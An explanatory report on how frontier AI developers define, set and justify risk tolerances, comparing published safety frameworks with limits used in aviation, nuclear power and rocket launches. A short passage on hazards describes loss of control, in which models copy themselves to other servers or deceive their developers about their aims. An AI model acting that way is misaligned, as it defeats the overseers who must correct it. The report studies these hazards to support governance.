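# Risk tolerances for AI hazards: how developers set them and how they explain them to outsiders

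## Why AI developers have to decide how much risk to accept

A risk tolerance, which many writers call a risk threshold, is the most risk of a stated kind that an organisation will accept. Some industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite this figure in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and urge AI companies to start experimenting with their own limits.

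Frontier AI developers build general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Such a model may help millions of people write software, and may also help a few of them break into a power company's network. The developer decides whether to train the model and later whether to release it, but people outside the company bear part of the consequences.

### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

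*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its vocabulary from international safety standards. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, injuries or economic loss. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

A garden swimming pool is a hazard to small children, and the harm it could cause is drowning. The risk depends on how likely a child is to drown over a summer and how severe that harm would be. The wet paving around the pool may cause far more accidents but still carry less risk, because most of those accidents end in a grazed knee. A fence with a locked gate lowers the risk. A visitor might still leave the gate open, and the risk that remains is called residual risk.

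For an AI model, the hazard might be the ability to explain, step by step, how to produce a dangerous pathogen. The harm is the illness and death an attack with the pathogen would cause, and the risk combines the likelihood of an attack with the number of people it would hurt. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for these instructions, run a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft. An attacker may still find a wording that gets past the filter, or steal the weights and remove the refusals. The residual risk is the likelihood and severity of an attack by those routes.

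Some definitions of "risk" are broader than this. ISO 31000, a general management standard, covers any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects, whereas the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 counts only harm. Koessler and colleagues also count only harm, and consider benefits later, when someone has to choose what level of risk is acceptable. Keeping these steps separate is useful because if a developer subtracted the benefits while still estimating the risk, outsiders could not tell how much harm it expected.

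### Going ahead means accepting some risk

Koessler and colleagues write that when a company decides to start a large training run or release a model, it will "necessarily accept some level of risk". In their example, a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the help of a system it deploys. The company may never have calculated that figure, and may only have asked its staff whether the model seemed safe enough, but the public bears the same risk either way.

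Training a model also carries risk before its release, because thieves can steal it and a capable model can do damage from inside the company's own computers.

A developer could refuse to accept any risk from its next model by not building it. If it does build the model, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Framing Risk* (2023) that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt draws resources away from the risks that most need them. NIST also points out that an inability to measure a system's risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low, so a company that releases a model without estimating its risk accepts that risk, whatever its level.

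So the developer's choice is whether to set the level of risk it accepts deliberately and write it down. In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues found that many companies said they weighed harms against benefits, but none had clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The closest was a pledge in Google's 2018 AI principles that, where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues are willing to call this a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one", since its effect depends almost entirely on how Google applies it.

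### The risk management cycle

Most risk management standards describe a similar sequence of stages, which Ziosi and colleagues group into five: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, a developer following these standards would decide which models and uses to examine, and write down its criteria, meaning how it will measure risk and how much risk it will accept. For cybercrime, a criterion in the form Koessler and colleagues suggest would be that the model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

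In the identification stage, staff and outside experts look for ways the model could lead to that damage, perhaps by finding flaws in a bank's software or by automating fraud, and record them in a register. In the analysis stage, the developer estimates, for each route, how likely the damage is with this model in criminals' hands and how large it would be. In the evaluation stage, it compares that estimate with the criterion. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the developer moves on to mitigation, where it adds safeguards, estimates the residual risk and compares again. It repeats this until the residual risk falls within the limit, or until it has no more safeguards to add and gives up the plan. Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation continue throughout all five stages.

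The later stages do not work without a criterion from the first. At evaluation, the developer would have an estimate but nothing to compare it with. It would not know when to stop adding safeguards, since it could nearly always add another. Even the analysts would have to guess whether to estimate deaths or dollars, and whether to cover one year or ten. Choosing the criterion after seeing the results is also a problem, because the developer will be tempted to choose one that the model passes.

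NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) similarly has organisations determine and document their risk tolerances while mapping a system's context, before they make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with it. Later they must show that the system's residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which they cannot do without having set one.

Developers cannot always follow this order strictly in practice. Frontier models acquire abilities that their developers did not plan for, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that an organisation may not know enough at the outset to fix its objectives, because these depend partly on what it learns in later stages. NIST also expects tolerances to change as systems and norms change. Developers still need a criterion at the start, but they will sometimes have good reason to revise it. Outsiders will then want to know whether a developer
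 revised its criterion because it had learned something new or because the result was inconvenient.

### The hazards for which developers set limits

Developers have concentrated on a short list of severe harms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Biological and chemical weapons come up most often. Eleven of the twelve companies name one or both, usually together with radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers fear that a model could give someone with modest training the help they would otherwise need from an expert, or help an expert design something worse than any known agent.

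Ten of the companies name cyberattack, and an eleventh, Cohere, lists malware. The concern is that a model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems on its own, or make attackers much more productive. Targets could include power grids and other infrastructure.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. In METR's table, only Naver and xAI use that phrase. Other companies track abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other servers and run without human help, or to deceive its developers about its aims. Several also track the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress so much that a company's safeguards can't keep up. Eight of the twelve companies cover loss of control in at least one of these ways.

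Manipulation, for example the use of a model to sway an election, appears on only two lists, those of Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

Some of these concerns have more evidence behind them than others. At the AI Action Summit in France in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together developers, researchers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, includes a warning against holding every hazard to the same standard, because cybercrime is an established problem with a record to study, while the risks from autonomous systems are newer. Participants also warned of groupthink, since developers who read one another's policies may all overlook the same thing.

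### From NIST's framework to the Seoul commitments

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on context. Where no law or industry guideline sets one, NIST tells organisations to define a "reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. It also says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, including catastrophic risk, development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage that risk. But the organisation still decides what counts as unacceptable, so a developer with a very high tolerance could follow the guidance faithfully.

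NIST is now revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The changes it lists, which the White House requested in July 2025, concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not risk tolerance.

A second line of work began among the developers. In 2023 METR proposed that AI companies adopt policies to keep the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level, and the first such policy appeared that September. These documents are generally called safety frameworks, though companies use names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". Each sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* soon recommended the central idea of these frameworks, advising companies to specify risk thresholds in advance and commit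 to specific responses.

The practice of a few companies became a promise by sixteen at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu were among those that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what they promised. They would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would also explain how they had chosen the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. If safeguards could not keep a model's risk below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy it at all. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations had agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds.

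The Seoul promise set firm requirements for what should follow from a threshold but gave companies latitude in defining one. They could use a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people would use the model, or other relevant factors, provided that somebody could check whether the model had crossed the threshold. A company could therefore keep its promise without ever stating a probability of harm.

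By December 2025 four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of these rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stated safeguards. *Issue Brief*, from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, explains this preference by noting that developers can test what a model is able to do but have little history from which to estimate how often harm will follow. The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't address how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, or whether the company considered that amount before it set the threshold.

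*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review of twelve developers' frameworks, finds the commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. The median score is about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. These weaknesses matter more now that California law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

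### The position in late 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework containing this threshold.

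Companies also delayed work on their models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said its delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

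OpenAI has since complained that its pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed that all developers adopt the same capability thresholds and prove their safeguards sufficient before passing each one. It added that society must decide how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence.

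## What a risk tolerance must state

OpenAI's proposal that all developers adopt the same capability thresholds concerns what a model is able to do. A risk tolerance concerns the harm that may follow. Koessler and colleagues define it as a limit on the level of estimated risk that is acceptable, and they express that level as a likelihood and a severity of harm. An imaginary developer might write one like this:

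> In any calendar year, our models must not raise the probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people, anywhere in the world, by more than 5 in a million.

An outsider with an estimate of the risk could check that estimate against this sentence. If any part of the sentence were missing, the outsider would have to guess what the developer had promised.

### The parts of the sentence

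The developer in this example counts deaths. It could have counted injuries or economic damage, or set its limit on an event that comes before the harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues expect the likelihood of such an event to be easier to estimate, but they think deciding what likelihood to accept is even harder than it is for the harm itself, because a group that acquires a weapon may never manage to use it.

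A risk tolerance pairs a severity with a probability, such as 1,000 deaths with a probability of 5 in a million. A developer that sets only this pair has no limit on attacks that kill 900 people, and is no stricter about an attack that kills a million than about one that kills 1,000. For deaths, regulators more often set several pairs, with lower probabilities for larger death tolls. They can draw these as a line on an F/N diagram, where the horizontal axis shows the number of deaths (N) and the vertical axis shows how often per year an event may kill at least that many people (F). Many regulators also limit the risk to any one person separately from the risk that a single event kills a group.

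Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, would eventually like developers to multiply probability by severity and limit the product. This is simpler than setting several pairs of probability and severity, but it ignores a difference that many people care about. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and a 1 in a million chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths, so a limit on the product treats them the same. A developer that sets several pairs can allow the first and forbid the second.

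The limit must state a time period because harm has less time to occur in an hour than in a year. Campos and colleagues calculate that US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is equivalent to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Someone who overlooked the units would think the hourly figure far stricter. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of twelve months, which fits the business year, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. If a model helps a group this year and the group attacks three years later, the attack could fall outside this year's limit. The developer should therefore say whether a year's limit covers deaths that result from the model's help that year or deaths that occur that year.

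US nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a nuclear plant for the individual limit and people within 50 miles for the limit on wider harm. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to cover harm anywhere, because an AI developer serves customers around the world and an attacker can reach almost any computer connected to the internet.

The developer must also decide which causal chains count. Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use, a harm counts if it would not have occurred without the model. That test alone would count too many harms, since a widely used model contributes in some small way to an enormous number of events. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only harm that stems directly from developing, deploying or using the model. That would include harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers who lose their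 jobs to AI. They admit that the line can be blurry. Because the example uses the word "raise", the developer must also state the baseline from which it measures the increase.

Finally, the sentence begins with "our models", which makes it a limit for one company. It could have been a limit for one model or for all developers combined, so two people could agree on a figure of 1 in 10,000 and have very different amounts of risk in mind. Official and academic definitions of risk tolerance differ on this point. NIST's definition covers a single organisation, while Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. NIST's glossary also lists a definition from manufacturing, the risk a manufacturer will accept "in pursuit of strategic goals and objectives", which does not mention the public.

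### Numbers, scenarios and words

The invented example states both probability and severity as numbers. Campos and colleagues give a template for economic harm in the same form: less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. For the near term, they suggest keeping the numerical probability but describing the severity as a scenario. Their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a large language model "enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure".

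A scenario helps when nobody can put a sensible figure on the harm, but it leaves more room for interpretation. "Damage" might mean an hour's power cut in one town or a month without electricity across a region. It is also unclear whether the 10% applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. If five companies each accepted a 10% risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

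A tolerance can also consist only of words. Koessler and colleagues give the example "only proceed if risk is deemed low", and note that regulators very rarely set limits this way. Two analysts can agree that a model adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster and still disagree about whether that is low. A developer with poor estimates may prefer words because a precise number would suggest knowledge it doesn't have. That concern is fair, but a range would address it better because it shows the reader how uncertain the developer is. Risk managers often work with ranges, such as a probability of 1–5% and a death toll of 10,000 to 100,000.

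### What developers' sentences contain

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, includes among the risks it covers a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. This resembles a risk tolerance because it gives two types of harm, a severity for each and a rough rule about causation, but it doesn't give a probability. Although OpenAI restricts the definition to "foreseeable and material" risks, which leaves out remote ones, it doesn't say how likely such an incident would have to be before the company held a model back.

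The line therefore marks which risks are in scope. It can't sensibly be read as a tolerance, because OpenAI would then accept any number of incidents that killed 50 people each, yet could never release a model with the slightest chance of contributing to 51 deaths. OpenAI addresses what it will accept later in the framework, where it commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" but gives no figure for those levels.

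Developers' policies use the phrase "severe harm" throughout, but the phrase specifies neither a severity nor a probability unless it is defined. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition sets a severity but not a probability. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but doesn't give a number for how low that risk must be. OpenAI's 2026 framework uses "severe harm" for much smaller events, including an attack that killed 200 people, which would fall far short of the 2025 definition.

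Even careful writers leave out parts of a risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on economic damage from cybercrime that includes a harm, a severity and a probability, but no time period. A company using it could not tell whether to add up the risk over a month or over the model's whole life.

### Terms that people confuse with a risk tolerance

A developer might set a capability threshold at the ability to guide someone with basic training through making a known biological weapon. But risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, their access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Suppose a developer keeps one copy of a model on its own servers for a few trusted scientists and publishes the weights of another. Both copies have the same capabilities, but the published one carries much more risk.

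Koessler and colleagues still recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, because testing a model's abilities is easier than estimating harm. But the labels for thresholds can be misleading. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define "risk tiers", which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says are based on what models can do.

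A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is less directly related to harm. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models have more potential to cause harm. But Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better training methods may produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and that many models above it may be harmless. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

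People use "red line" for something they want to rule out. The closest equivalent in developers' policies is what the Frontier Model Forum calls an outcome-based threshold, an approach Meta took in 2025. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, describes how someone could use a model to cause each one, and tests whether its model would "uniquely enable" any of these scenarios. A company can keep a red line about its own actions, such as never publishing the weights of a certain model, but it can't guarantee that nobody will ever use its model in a biological attack. For outcomes like that, it still needs to set an acceptable probability so that it can tell when its safeguards are good enough.

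Businesses use the term "risk appetite" for the losses, lawsuits or reputational damage they will accept in pursuit of their goals, and in that setting it can mean the same as "risk tolerance". But a company that states how much risk to itself it will accept hasn't stated how much danger it will impose on other people.

A safety margin is the gap between the level of risk that triggers action and the level that would be unacceptable. If the developer in the invented example stops and adds safeguards whenever its estimate reaches 1 in a million, it has a margin of 4 in a million in case the estimate is too low. Developers can also build in a margin when they assess capabilities. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Readers will find it hard to judge what such a margin achieves without a stated tolerance,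 because they can see where the company acts but not the level of risk it is trying to stay below.

### Why scope changes the number

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and limits the expected number of public casualties. It used to set a separate limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gases and the distant effects of an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 1 per 10,000 launches, or 100 per million, for all three hazards combined.

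The FAA hardly changed the total permitted risk. The new limit is more than three times each of the old ones, but the three old limits together already allowed 90 in a million. The main difference is that an operator can now divide the total among the hazards as it needs to. A rocket with 60 in a million from debris and almost nothing from the other hazards would have failed under the old rule but passes under the new one.

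The FAA also decided that operators should state their estimates to one significant figure. An estimate of 149 in a million therefore rounds down to 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, and passes. ACTA, a launch risk analysis company, objected that this raised the real limit to about 50% above the one used by the Air Force and NASA. The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. For one launch of the Delta II, a rocket with more than 200 flights, valid methods put the probability of failure anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. The FAA is right that nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of 100 in a million from one of 149 in a million, but ACTA's objection also has merit because a looser limit allows more risk over many launches.

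Launch and reentry now each have a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, so an orbital mission with both may carry a risk of up to 2 in 10,000. ACTA noticed that neither limit covers the risk to people on the ground from a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls out of control. The FAA agreed and explained that the law gives it no power to license an accidental reentry.

In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* still limited collective risk to 0.0001 expected casualties per launch and the risk to any one member of the public to 1 in a million per launch. Because these limits apply to each launch, they don't restrict the total for the year. Ten launches at the collective limit would add up to 0.001 expected casualties, and 200 launches to 0.02. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety has recommended an annual limit for the collective risk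 while keeping the individual limit per mission. A per-model limit in AI has the same weakness if a developer releases many models a year.

### Dividing one limit among many developers

A regulator could arrive at the 5 in a million in the example at the start of this section as follows. Suppose it decides that the whole AI industry may raise the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people by no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Five developers each have to manage four hazards: biological attack, chemical attack, cyberattack and loss of control. Probabilities this small can simply be added, so the regulator divides the limit into 5 × 4 = 20 equal shares. One in 10,000 is 100 in a million, so each share is 5 in a million.

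Now suppose the regulator announces the limit of 1 in 10,000 but doesn't say that it covers the whole industry. Each developer might apply the whole limit to its own models and divide it among the four hazards, or apply the whole limit to each hazard separately.

| How developers read the limit | Risk allowed to each developer for each hazard, per year | Possible total for the industry, per year |
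|---|---|---|
| One limit for the whole industry | 5 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| One limit for each developer | 25 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| One limit for each developer and each hazard | 100 in a million | 1 in 500 |

In the last row, the public faces twenty times the risk the regulator meant to allow. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 4%, compared with 0.2% under the intended limit. Each developer could still truthfully report that it had stayed within 1 in 10,000, and an auditor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

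The shares don't have to be equal. A regulator might give more to a hazard that is expensive to control, or to a developer with many more users. The regulator also has to allow for new developers. If a sixth starts, each share must fall to about 4.2 in a million, or the total will rise to 1.2 in 10,000. A company that sets its tolerance on its own can't do this division properly, because it doesn't know how much risk the others have already taken.

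## How an acceptable level of risk is chosen

The regulator in the example above began with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole AI industry, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A real regulator would have to defend its figure. Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries and found three main ways of setting them. Some regulators look at the risks people already accept, most seem to copy limits from elsewhere, and a few weigh costs against benefits.

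To see how each method would work for AI, imagine a model that helps biologists find new medicines sooner but could also help a terrorist group make a biological weapon.

### Looking at what people already accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had arrived by trial and error at acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the accidental deaths it caused. If so, analysts could work out those balances from accident records and economic statistics. This approach is called revealed preference because it relies on what people do rather than what they say.

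Starr compared miners' wages with their accident rates, then estimated the deaths and benefits from a range of voluntary and involuntary activities. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

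Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and could not reproduce his third-power rule. They subtracted $2 an hour from miners' pay, because most of the wage is for ordinary work, and found that risk then rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. The best-fitting power was 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones, but the involuntary line was fitted to only three points because they dropped a fourth, natural hazards, which Starr had placed on his chart arbitrarily. The new voluntary and involuntary lines crossed, so they called any fixed ratio between the two kinds of risk speculative.

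The estimates of benefit also depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, based on the income the United States would lose without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100, based on the output of the electricity industry. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk a thousandfold.

Better accident records would still show only the risks people ran, which may differ greatly from the risks they thought they were running. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue in *Risk within Reason* that society overreacts to some risks and virtually ignores others. If they are right, a limit based on past behaviour will repeat the same mistakes.

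In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly what level of risk they found acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe that survey and their own 2013 repeat of it in *What makes risk acceptable?*. The original participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands. One group scored the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and another group scored the risk of dying from each. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The researchers divided the risk score by that factor to get an acceptable level. In 2013, for example, one group gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which makes the acceptable score 6.3.

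In half of the 1978 judgements, participants said the activity should be safer, which counts against Starr's assumption that society has accepted existing levels of risk. The judgements weakly supported his idea that people tolerate more risk when the benefits are greater, with correlations between benefit and acceptable risk of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups.

Fox-Glassman and Weber did not find that link in 2013, when they put the same questions to 75 people online. These participants ranked the risks in much the same order as the League members had, but they judged two-thirds of them acceptable. They gave handguns the highest risk score but were content with the current level of risk. They wanted skiing to become 7 to 12 times safer, but nuclear power, which they rated the least voluntary item on the list, only about 2.5 times safer. These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim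 that people accept voluntary risks a thousand times as great as involuntary ones, although the sample is too small to settle the matter.

People's behaviour reveals very little about how much risk they would accept from a model that could help make a weapon. Its users would not know how much it adds to the risk of an attack, and many of the people an attack would kill never chose to use it. Surveys need no accident record, but Fox-Glassman and Weber warned their participants that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", and those participants were judging familiar things such as bicycles and vaccinations. Surveys are probably more useful for finding out what people care about, such as dread and lack of control, than for putting a number on acceptable risk.

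### Borrowing limits from other industries

A regulator that copies a limit from another technology avoids this work and can say that it treats deaths from both technologies alike. The best-known candidate is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. In 1983, US nuclear regulators instead compared nuclear power with coal, which they called "the competing form of generating electricity". The comparison was sensible because both provide the same benefit. The regulators use the resulting safety goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements.

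The UK's nuclear regulator has two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The principle comes from the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and nuclear, aerospace and shipping regulators elsewhere have since adopted it.

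Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of dying because of it. That is 0.02 expected deaths a year. A new safeguard would halve that number for $100,000 a year. If the regulator values preventing one death at $6 million, the safeguard is worth $60,000 a year, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator should probably install it anyway, because $100,000 is not grossly more than $60,000. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year, the operator could refuse.

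Critics call ALARP vague, and the example shows why, since nobody has said whether a cost of $300,000 would be grossly disproportionate. They also say it causes harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. But unlike a single limit, ALARP gives operators a reason to keep improving after they have met the limit.

Many regulators limit the risk to any one person to 1 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues think this agreement may result from copying, which would make it weaker evidence that the limit is right. Econlib traces the US "one in a million" standard to the Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was essentially equivalent to zero. US officials applied it to an imaginary person who lives within 200 metres of a polluting plant for seventy years. One in a million over seventy years is about 70 times stricter than one in a million every year, so a regulator that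 copied the number without its time period would have a very different limit.

### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Regulators usually draw these limits on an F/N diagram, the chart of yearly frequency against number of deaths described earlier. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. An analyst plots the estimates for an activity as a curve, which falls towards the right because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. The regulator's limit is a line on the same chart, and the risk is too high at any death toll where the curve is above that line. If the regulator draws two lines, the area between them is usually the ALARP region.

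A steeper line shows a stronger aversion to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 people, and an accident that kills ten times as many must be 100 times less likely. The table compares this limit with a less steep line, on which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be only ten times less likely.

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit on the gentler line | Yearly limit on the Dutch line |
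|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing at least 10 people and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing at least 1,000. It meets the gentler limit at both points. Its risk is well below the Dutch line at 10 deaths, but ten times higher than that line allows at 1,000.

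Actual limits differ far more than this. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion (Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials*, 2020). The first is a UK limit for transporting dangerous substances, and the second is a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Each authority also sets a higher level that it treats as unacceptable, 1 in 10,000 for the UK limit and 1 in a billion for the Swiss one.

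Scope may explain some of this hundred-thousandfold gap. If the UK figure covers a whole activity and the Swiss figure covers one site, the Swiss figure must be lower. But a thousand Swiss sites, each at its limit, would together have a 1 in 100 million chance, still 100 times lower than the UK figure. Aversion to large accidents may explain more, since the choice of slope alone made a hundredfold difference in the table. The two governments may also have placed different values on what the activities provide.

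Precedent alone can't justify a limit when existing limits vary this widely, though the variation doesn't show that they are arbitrary. The hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000 for the AI industry would equal the UK's unacceptable level and be 100,000 times Switzerland's. A developer that wanted a loose limit could cite the UK, and its critics could respond with the Swiss figure. Limits on the risk to one person leave less room for such choices. Ehrhart and colleagues recommend accepting involuntary risks below 3 in 10 million a year, which is fairly close to the usual limit of 1 in a million.

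A developer that borrowed the aviation limit for the biology model would first have to decide what counts as a flight hour. If it treats the model as one aircraft in continuous flight, the limit allows about a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If it counts each user's hours separately and a million people are using the model at any moment, the same limit allows almost nine catastrophes a year. The comparison of nuclear power with coal is a better example to follow, because the developer could ask what risks society accepts from other ways of speeding up medicine. It would still have trouble finding one with as many other uses as a general-purpose model.

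### Weighing costs against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis expresses harms and benefits in the same unit, usually money, and a risk counts as acceptable if the benefits are larger. To include deaths, analysts need to value reductions in the risk of death. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* explains that American workers earn about $61 more a year, on average, for facing an annual accident risk of 1 in 100,000. Multiplying $61 by 100,000 gives $6.1 million per life. Agencies use such figures to value the removal of small risks, not the life of any particular person. The figures come from people's behaviour, so they share the weaknesses of revealed preference, including that it is hard to tell how much of a wage is payment for danger.

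Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had set limits by systematic cost-benefit analysis. The main exception is shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit to society is needed to outweigh the risk of one death. They took this ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Suppose airlines had $1 billion in revenue for every death. The acceptable risk for a ferry company with revenue of $20 million a year would then be 0.02 expected deaths a year, or an average of one every fifty years.

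The method allows more risk where there is more benefit, and anyone can check the calculation. But revenue is a poor measure of the benefits AI might provide. A scientific discovery could save many lives yet earn its developer far less than a popular entertainment product. The ratio also assumes that aviation balances risk and benefit correctly, so the regulators were still copying another industry's standard.

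Suppose releasing the biology model would save 100 lives a year through earlier medicines, and the only attack it could assist would kill 1,000 people. Under this method, if every death counts equally, the benefits outweigh the expected harm until the chance of an attack reaches 10% a year. That is 1,000 times the chance at which an accident killing 1,000 people becomes unacceptable under the UK limit for dangerous substances. Anyone who finds 10% shocking must think something matters besides the expected number of deaths.

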